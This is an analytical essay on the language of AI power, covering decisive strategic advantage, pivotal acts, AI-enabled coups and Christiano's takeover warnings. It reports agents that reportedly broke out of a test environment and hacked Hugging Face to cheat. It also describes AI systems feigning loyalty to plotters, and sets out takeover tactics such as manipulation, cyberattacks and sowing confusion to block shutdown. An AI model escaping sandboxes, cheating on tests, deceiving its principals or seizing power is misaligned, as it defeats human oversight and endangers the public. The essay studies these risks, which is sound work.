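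In a September 2026 television interview reported by Burg and Jekielek, Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, made the broader claim that anyone commanding an army of superintelligences could in effect control the country. This is plausible if nobody else has anything comparable. If several companies and the government each had such an army, none of them would automatically be in charge. Nationalising the companies would not satisfy Kokotajlo, because it would shift the power to the presidency.

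### War, mass death and permanent rule

The worst outcomes go well beyond a change of government. Between countries, the obvious danger is war, either because a rival attacks before the lead becomes decisive or because the leading country tries to disarm its rival and misses a few missiles. Within a country, a coup leader could replace his closest allies with AI once he no longer needed them. If he needed nobody's labour, he would also have one less reason to keep people alive. Forethought warns that such unchecked power could lead to atrocities.

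A coup leader's death might not end his regime, because he could leave AI systems to pursue his goals far into the future. If AI had also given his country extreme dominance over the others, the coup could determine who ruled the world. A coup in the United States could then take the government from American voters and also impose its leader on people in other countries, who never had a vote in American elections.

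Permanent rule of this kind requires AI that stays loyal for as long as the regime lasts. Forethought points out that the plotters might be using AI systems that only pretend to share their goals, in which case the coup might succeed only until the AI systems seized power themselves.

### When the AI holds the advantage

In 2014 Paul Christiano doubted that a small group could get far ahead of the rest of the world. In three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he argued that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. In such a takeover, AI systems would gain power over humans in general, so his new fear does not depend on one company getting ahead of the others. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself.

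Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if humans could not keep the environment habitable. He says human sovereignty and self-determination would end even if everyone lived. The government of the country that built the AI would lose its authority along with every other government.

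On the second night, he told his audience that if progress continues as it has since 2018, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) lists the means he thinks these systems could use, including cyberattacks, manipulation, novel weapons and control of robots.

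*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) also quotes him explaining why a government might fail to shut such systems down. An AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then took dramatic action, the public might not know whether the AI had caused the crisis or whether officials or technology companies were abusing it. The same confusion could wreck an international agreement, because governments would have to agree on what was happening before they could act together.

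Christiano says that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He expects the actual chance to be much lower but still exceptionally high. He calls these estimates subjective and has no quantitative model behind them. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. A week after the first lecture, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk of a takeover within a year was more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent.

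His evidence is mostly about the speed of progress. He cited a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, on which the share AI systems did acceptably rose from under 2 per cent to about 40 per cent in a year. He also thought AI had achieved more in mathematics during October than in the previous decade, and he feared that machine learning research could be next. These results support his warning that AI may soon speed up its own development, but they are weaker evidence about whether the resulting systems would try to seize power.

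He based that on an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents a security test, and at least 700 of them worked together to break out of the test environment and hack into Hugging Face so that they could cheat. Christiano argues that the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Because these exceptions are large, the attack is good evidence that AI agents will break rules together to get a high score, but much weaker evidence that they would fight a government to get one.

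In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks many people doubt that such an incident could escalate. He himself accepts the reasoning that an AI with a hard enough task may do best by taking over whoever grades it, and may then need more power to protect what it has taken. But he says the AI might instead get its high score and lose interest, decide that a takeover was too risky, or give itself away while people could still stop it.

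### Promises of restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not trample them even if it gained the power to do so. They aren't sure that anyone could gain a decisive strategic advantage, but they think fear of one could be enough to start a war. They answer the objection that reassurance would be a concession to adversaries by pointing out that the United States would benefit from avoiding the war. During the Cold War, it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of victory.

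The simplest measure is a public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty. Breaking such a promise would damage a government's reputation, which normally gives it a reason to keep its word. But a promise on its own is least credible when a government could gain overwhelming power, which is when rivals would most need to rely on it. An aggressive government could promise restraint, wait until it had that power and then break the promise, because the gain would far exceed the damage to its reputation. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, and other countries could do little to punish a state that no longer needed them. Even a sincere promise might fail, because a new leader could abandon it or power could change the leader who made it.

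Patell and Guest think restraint becomes more feasible when rivals are uncertain. A rival must weigh the chances that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one and that it will use it to trample the rival. Suppose the rival would go to war over a 5 per cent chance of all three. If it was sure that an advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, it would need to be at least 95 per cent confident of American restraint. If it saw a 30 per cent chance that an advantage was possible and, if so, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it, about 67 per cent confidence would be enough. A modest promise could then prevent a war, especially if the rival expected to catch up within a few years. But the promise would be much less effective if AI progress convinced the rival that an advantage was possible and close.

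Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to trample anyone. These would be far more credible than promises because they would not depend on the goodwill of future leaders, but it is hard to find one that works and that a leading state would accept. One step they say a government could begin now is writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave. A foreign government would have trouble checking which model a secret military project was using, so this step could reassure it only as part of a larger package.

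Companies acting alone would find it even harder to reassure foreign governments. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated this as an extension of American state power. A pledge by Anthropic or OpenAI might therefore mean little to the Chinese government unless the American government backed it.

Domestic promises have a similar weakness. The accord that Trump and leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary and relies on internal controls, outside auditors and company boards. Kokotajlo thinks self-regulation is not enough and wants the government to require the largest developers to slow down and shift resources from autonomous AI development to serving customers and medical research. A law with penalties would be more credible than a pledge, but Trump has argued that the United States must not stifle growth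 because China could take the lead.

Christiano thinks AI developers should probably slow down immediately, by not training bigger and smarter models, until they have built the means to slow down later. He told Patel that they should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and American companies could no longer stop safely even if they saw their own AI going wrong. Because a slowdown would begin before anybody held overwhelming power, nobody would have to trust the holder. But the leader would have to give up some of its lead, and rivals might use the time to catch up. Mowshowitz thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up by their own efforts, even during a substantial pause, but he agrees that theft could be a much bigger problem.

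## Whether the vocabulary hides what is at stake

Saying that a country will "gain a decisive strategic advantage" could mean that it will sink its rivals' submarines or that it will grow too rich for anyone to resist. The objection to the phrase is that people can use it to discuss conquest, coups or permanent rule without saying who loses, how they lose or for how long. The same objection applies to "pivotal act", because the term describes an act by its good effect on the distant future and leaves out the people it is done to.

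The same problem arose earlier in nuclear strategy. Pimpale recalls that early in the Cold War several American hawks, some of them senior officers, argued for a "preventive war" against the Soviet Union. Eisenhower, speaking of the same war, answered that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

### Several meanings for each phrase

Writers who use "decisive strategic advantage" don't all mean what Bostrom meant. Barnett and Scher come close to his meaning in their glossary, where the holder could achieve world domination and nobody could effectively challenge it. Elsewhere in the same document they use the term for "a large military advantage over the rest of the world", which is a much smaller advantage. Patell and Guest add that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely. Pimpale finds Bostrom vague about what winning would look like,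 so he asks whether an actor could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own.

The meaning of "pivotal act" has also drifted. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, complains that many people take it to mean some dystopian version of using AGI to take over the world. An online explainer, *What are "pivotal acts"?*, describes a milder popular meaning, in which anything that significantly delays AI counts. Attacking a single AI lab might be a pivotal act in that sense, but not in Yudkowsky's, because he had in mind acts that use a powerful AI.

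| Phrase | What the actor can do | What the definition leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage (Bostrom) | Achieve complete world domination | The means, the duration and whether the holder would do it |
| Decisive military advantage (in common use) | Defeat any rival's armed forces | What happens to the defeated country |
| Strategic monopoly (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Overturn nuclear deterrence and subject rivals to its will | What it would demand of them |
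| Decisive strategic advantage (Patell and Guest) | Secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power", indefinitely | Who inside the state decides what it prefers |
| Decisive strategic advantage (Pimpale) | Halt all rivals' stronger technology while continuing its own, with a plausible will to do so | What else it would control |
| Pivotal act (Arbital) | Make a large positive difference a billion years later | Who has to be forced, if anyone |
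| Pivotal act (popular) | Take over the world with AI, or hold AI back for a while | Whether the result is good |

These differences change which events count as giving someone a decisive strategic advantage. Pimpale gives the example of an enforceable treaty that creates a single international AI project and punishes countries that defect. By his definition, the project's leaders would jointly hold a decisive strategic advantage, even if nobody fired a shot. Most supporters of such a treaty would say they were proposing it to *prevent* anyone from gaining one. He also argues that a bioweapon that kills 99 per cent of humanity and spares a chosen few could give a terrorist group a decisive strategic advantage but not a democracy, since no democracy would use it. By Bostrom's definition, the democracy's unwillingness to use the weapon would make no difference.

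### How an argument slides

An argument that one country will gain a decisive strategic advantage can seem to work only because "decisive" leaves out whom the advantage is over. Suppose somebody argues that an AI several years beyond today's would let its owner overpower any country using today's AI, that the United States will build such an AI first, and that the United States will therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find the first claim plausible. But by the time the United States has that AI, its rivals will no longer be using today's. They may be six months behind, and the first claim doesn't show that the United States could overpower a country that close.

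The vocabulary also makes it easy to confuse winning a war with ruling the loser. The American-led coalition of 1991, Aschenbrenner's own example, had a decisive military advantage over Iraq. It drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein governed Iraq for another 12 years. When the United States overthrew him in 2003, it took Baghdad in about three weeks and then spent years failing to control the country. An AI might make occupation easier as well as victory, but that claim requires a separate argument.

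It is just as easy to overlook how long the dominance would last. Suppose a state dominates the world and has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing that position, through a leak, a revolt or a rival's invention. The chance that it still dominates after n years is 0.95^n, which falls below half in the fourteenth year and to about 8 per cent after fifty. Fifty years of such rule would be terrible for a lot of people, but it would not be permanent. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, the state would need to cut the yearly risk to about one in a thousand. Patell and Guest's definition requires that the power be kept "indefinitely", so it is not enough to show how a state could gain it.

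Politicians also use "dominance" ambiguously. In January 2025, the Trump administration declared that American policy was to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". That could mean selling most of the world's chips and chatbots, or it could mean using AI to dominate other countries. A foreign government can't tell from the declaration which one the administration meant.

### Enough for a catastrophe

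A sceptic may make the reverse mistake, showing that no AI could take over the world and concluding that nobody needs to worry. Sotala wanted to block this inference in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter that proposed the weaker "major strategic advantage". He counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being around the world and kill ten million people or more. An AI could do that without being superhuman at everything. It might need only one of what he calls crucial capabilities, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, and how good it had to be would depend on the strength of the defences.

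In his summary of the chapter, Sotala explains why an AI might attack before it was strong enough to win. If two AIs are each preparing to take over, each risks being too late if it waits. An AI that thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding now and a 2 per cent chance next year may try now. In one of his scenarios, many half-capable AIs reason this way, and although none of them comes close to world domination, together they do enormous damage before people contain them.

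His category is useful, but "advantage" is an odd name for it. As Sotala points out, whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could already start a third world war. By his definition, several presidents therefore have a major strategic advantage today, including over each other. Because he defined the category by deaths, it also excludes a coup that kills nobody and lasts for centuries, so people who want to discuss that danger still need to name it separately.

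### Questions for anyone planning to win

Barnett and Scher's 2025 agenda for MIRI contains about 400 research questions, and one they mark as especially important is "What does this decisive strategic advantage look like?" They ask it about a hypothetical US government project to build superintelligence and take control of AI worldwide. They want to know which weapons or abilities would decide the conflict, and whether other countries could retaliate. They ask whether it would be enough to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons and AI, and whether cyberattacks alone, or propaganda and persuasion alone, could be enough. They also ask what the world would look like afterwards, how it would avoid permanent authoritarian rule, and how little the winner could interfere in other countries while keeping the world stable.

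They oppose the project, so they have a motive to make it look badly thought out. They also admit that they may have misread the people whose plans they describe, and they invite corrections. But the vagueness is a practical problem even for someone who thinks the project is morally right, and a supporter would need the answers more than they do. If developers knew which capability they wanted, they might be able to stop at a less intelligent AI, with less risk of losing control of it. They would have no such stopping point if they planned to build a superintelligence first and decide how to win later.

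Some writers have begun to specify how one actor could dominate and who would lose. Pimpale lists eight possible routes to domination, including drone swarms, cyberweapons and the capture of industry, and plans to examine who could use each one, what materials it needs, how long it would take and how others could counter it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the think tank IAPS, identifies China as the loser if the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage. It argues that a superintelligence that escaped American control and disempowered both countries would be no better for China than that outcome.

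The best defence of the general term is that nobody can foresee the means. Pimpale's last route is "unknown unknowns", and a term that covered only drones and hacking would be useless if a superintelligence found something else. But he also argues that the first dangerous inventions will probably be ones people already anticipate, which weakens this defence. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about thirty years before they were built, by working from the physics of his day.

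If the weapon is a complete surprise, planners can be excused for not describing it. But they can state now whether the winner intends to remove foreign governments, when it would give up its power and who would have to agree, because these are choices.

### Should people stop saying "pivotal act"?

Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, objected to people stretching the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. In the discussion that followed, one researcher replied that it would be better to drop the term altogether. He thought it introduced "an artificial and confusing discontinuity" among the things people could do and encouraged them to think up heroic deeds. Reducing the danger from AI is a messy problem, and he suspected that finding a pivotal act, which sounds tidier, was actually harder. He challenged readers to name one pivotal act from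 the past three billion years.

He drew a comparison with a nuclear power station. A squad of commandos could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by bursting into the control room, shooting everyone and shutting the reactor down safely. Such heroics are possible, but reactors are safe mostly because they have many layers of protection, which stop one failure from causing the next.

A defender of the term replied that these objections were very general, and that a rule of thumb against heroics can't be used to tell when an exception has arisen. He argued that AGI would be new, so the lack of earlier pivotal acts proved little. He also thought concrete plans only seem harder than vague ones because their difficulties are easier to see. That is true of a lot of planning, but the plan for the power station is also concrete, with pumps, valves and procedures, and it doesn't rely on a hero. His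 case therefore depends on his other premise, that one unsafe AI would be fatal and ordinary precautions could not stop it. Choosing different words can't settle whether that claim about AI is true.

Mayer defends the term by arguing that a pivotal act need not be sudden or single. He says any sequence of actions can be given one name, so a plan carried out over many years by many people could qualify if it was very likely to save us. This broader definition addresses the complaint about heroics, but it also makes "pivotal act" cover most of what Critch meant by a pivotal *process*. Two people could then agree that the world needs a pivotal act while one is thinking of a secret raid and the other of a UN agency.

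Mayer also concedes more to the popular meaning than his title suggests. He writes that preventing every misaligned AGI takes a lot of control over the world, and that in this sense somebody has to take the world over "at least to a certain extent". His best counterexample, in which no one would be in charge, is an article so clear and infectious that every reader understands alignment too well to build a dangerous AI by accident. He thinks the article might still work if some readers wanted to build such an AI on purpose, because it could create enough support for effective regulation, but then the regulators would be in charge.

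Yudkowsky had a different worry, that researchers would stretch the word to make minor projects sound important. Arbital's entry, which LessWrong now hosts, acknowledges that the word would be unnecessary if people could reliably measure how much each project helps. Its strict definition may protect funders from exaggerated claims, but it was not meant to address the interests of someone whose datacentre others plan to melt.

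### "Burn all GPUs" as plain speaking

When Critch proposed his AI immune system, a network of devices that would shut down rogue AIs, Yudkowsky accused *him* of hiding what was at stake. He asked about the "world global dictatorship" that would run the devices, the violence it would use against countries that refused monitoring, and whether AI drones would kill political leaders who objected. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary". A plan sounds less scary when it is vague, and he referred Critch to George Orwell's 1946 essay "Politics and the English Language", which criticizes the use of words like "pacification" for the bombing of villages.

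This is a strong reply. Critch had described devices that would "physically shut down" equipment, and its owner might well object. The questions about refusal are fair to ask of any plan to stop AI everywhere, however many countries take part.

Yudkowsky's own phrase, however, reveals only part of what is at stake. It conveys the scale of the act, and few people could hear it and think of a gentle reform. But it names only computer chips as the target, leaving out hospitals that lose their computers, soldiers guarding a datacentre or a government deciding whether to retaliate. It also describes only an example, since Yudkowsky has not disclosed the act he would prefer.

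His allies can use language as mild as Critch's. One of them offered a milder pivotal act, in which fast-running copies of the best thinkers monitor the world's AI projects and "locally intervene" before anything dangerous happens, in a "more surgical" way than destroying property. This description leaves out whom they would act against and what they would do. The same writer argued for long, candid discussions of pivotal acts, because a stigma would leave people unprepared if one turned out to be necessary. That is a good reason to allow such discussions, and an equally good reason for the people in them to spell out what the intervention would involve.

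### Who gains from talk of a race

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, questions the motives behind talk of an AI arms race with China, an idea it calls "a critical asset for US AI firms". It says the idea brings these firms government support and lets them present any call for accountability as a threat to the national interest. The institute reports that opponents of regulation used the arms race as a key argument against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a broad AI accountability bill. More recently, OpenAI argued that letting AI companies train on copyrighted work was a matter of national security.

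The last example is the most telling, because copyright is only distantly related to the survival of the free world. The word "race" helps to connect them by implying that every obstacle to an American company slows the country down. It also lets people make this argument without explaining what the country would do if it won.

But a claim can be true even if a company profits from it. AI Now also shows that the rivalry with China doesn't always benefit companies, since it produced export controls that left Nvidia and the software company Oracle deeply unhappy. And AI Now shows that people used the argument, but not that any of these bills would have passed without it. The charge is a reason to check what companies say about China against other evidence, but it doesn't establish how far ahead anyone is or whether a lead would be decisive.

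### One sentence, written out

Aschenbrenner's chapter in Situational Awareness opens with this sentence: "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage." The verb "give" normally needs somebody to receive the gift, and here there is nobody. There is also nobody on the losing side. With the details he supplies later in the chapter, the sentence might read:

> If the United States government controls the first superintelligence, it will be able to out-produce China and any other country that defies it and to disable their armed forces, including their nuclear weapons. It might do this by hacking military systems, finding submarines with better sensors and sabotaging missiles with tiny drones. It will offer their governments terms they cannot safely refuse and keep this power for as long as it chooses. American voters and allied governments may have agreed to this,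 but nobody will have asked the people of the defeated countries.

Most of this comes from Aschenbrenner himself, who describes the means openly and with some relish. The sentence about how long the power lasts is a guess, because he sets no date for giving it up, and the sentences about consent state what he leaves unsaid. A reader can now dispute each part separately. Someone might accept the claims about hacking but doubt those about submarines, or accept all of it and ask why allied governments would agree.

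The longer version isn't neutral either, because another writer could have picked milder means, such as missile defences that make an invasion of Taiwan hopeless. The consequences of holding back should also be spelled out. "If the United States holds back, the Chinese Communist Party may be able to do all of this to Americans" is an equally plain statement, and it supports racing.

Plans to stop AI by agreement also need to be described in detail. Barnett and Scher define their proposed halt as "collectively enforced" and "lasting as long as is needed to ensure safety". Those phrases leave out who would enforce the halt against a country that never signed, how they would do it, and who would decide that the halt is no longer needed. Barnett and Scher list many of these as open questions, which is more than most planners do, but a reader who saw only the definition would not know that force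 might be involved.

### Does the wording change anyone's judgement?

All of this assumes that people would judge the plans differently if they heard them in plainer words. There is good evidence that wording can affect people's choices in general. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safer programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent did when it was described as letting 400 die.

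Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on "decisive strategic advantage" or "pivotal act", though it would not be hard. Researchers could give everyone the same full account of a plan, call it "gaining a decisive strategic advantage" for half of them and "conquering the world" for the rest, and ask whether they approved. If the true approval rates were 50 and 40 per cent, a study with about 390 people in each group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A separate test could show some people only the phrase and others the full account, then ask both groups to list who might be harmed. If those who saw only the phrase left out foreign civilians much more often, the phrase would be hiding some of the harm. Ideally the participants would include officials and AI researchers, since people who have used a term for years may no longer react to it as students do.

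The only evidence so far is anecdotal, and it is mixed. One of Mayer's readers, who otherwise agreed with him, thought that picturing a single violent act made the term sound "authoritarian, crazy, fantastical and off-putting" to anyone in real politics. If so, the term has been putting people on their guard rather than hiding the stakes. The best evidence on the other side is Mayer's own experience. Before writing his article, he had assumed without noticing that every pivotal act must give somebody great power. After rereading the definition, he thought he might be able to come up with acts that would not have occurred to him before.

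Plain words don't always put people off, either. Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, was trying to impress investors when he told them on a call in early 2025 that part of the company's purpose was "to scare our enemies and, on occasion, kill them".
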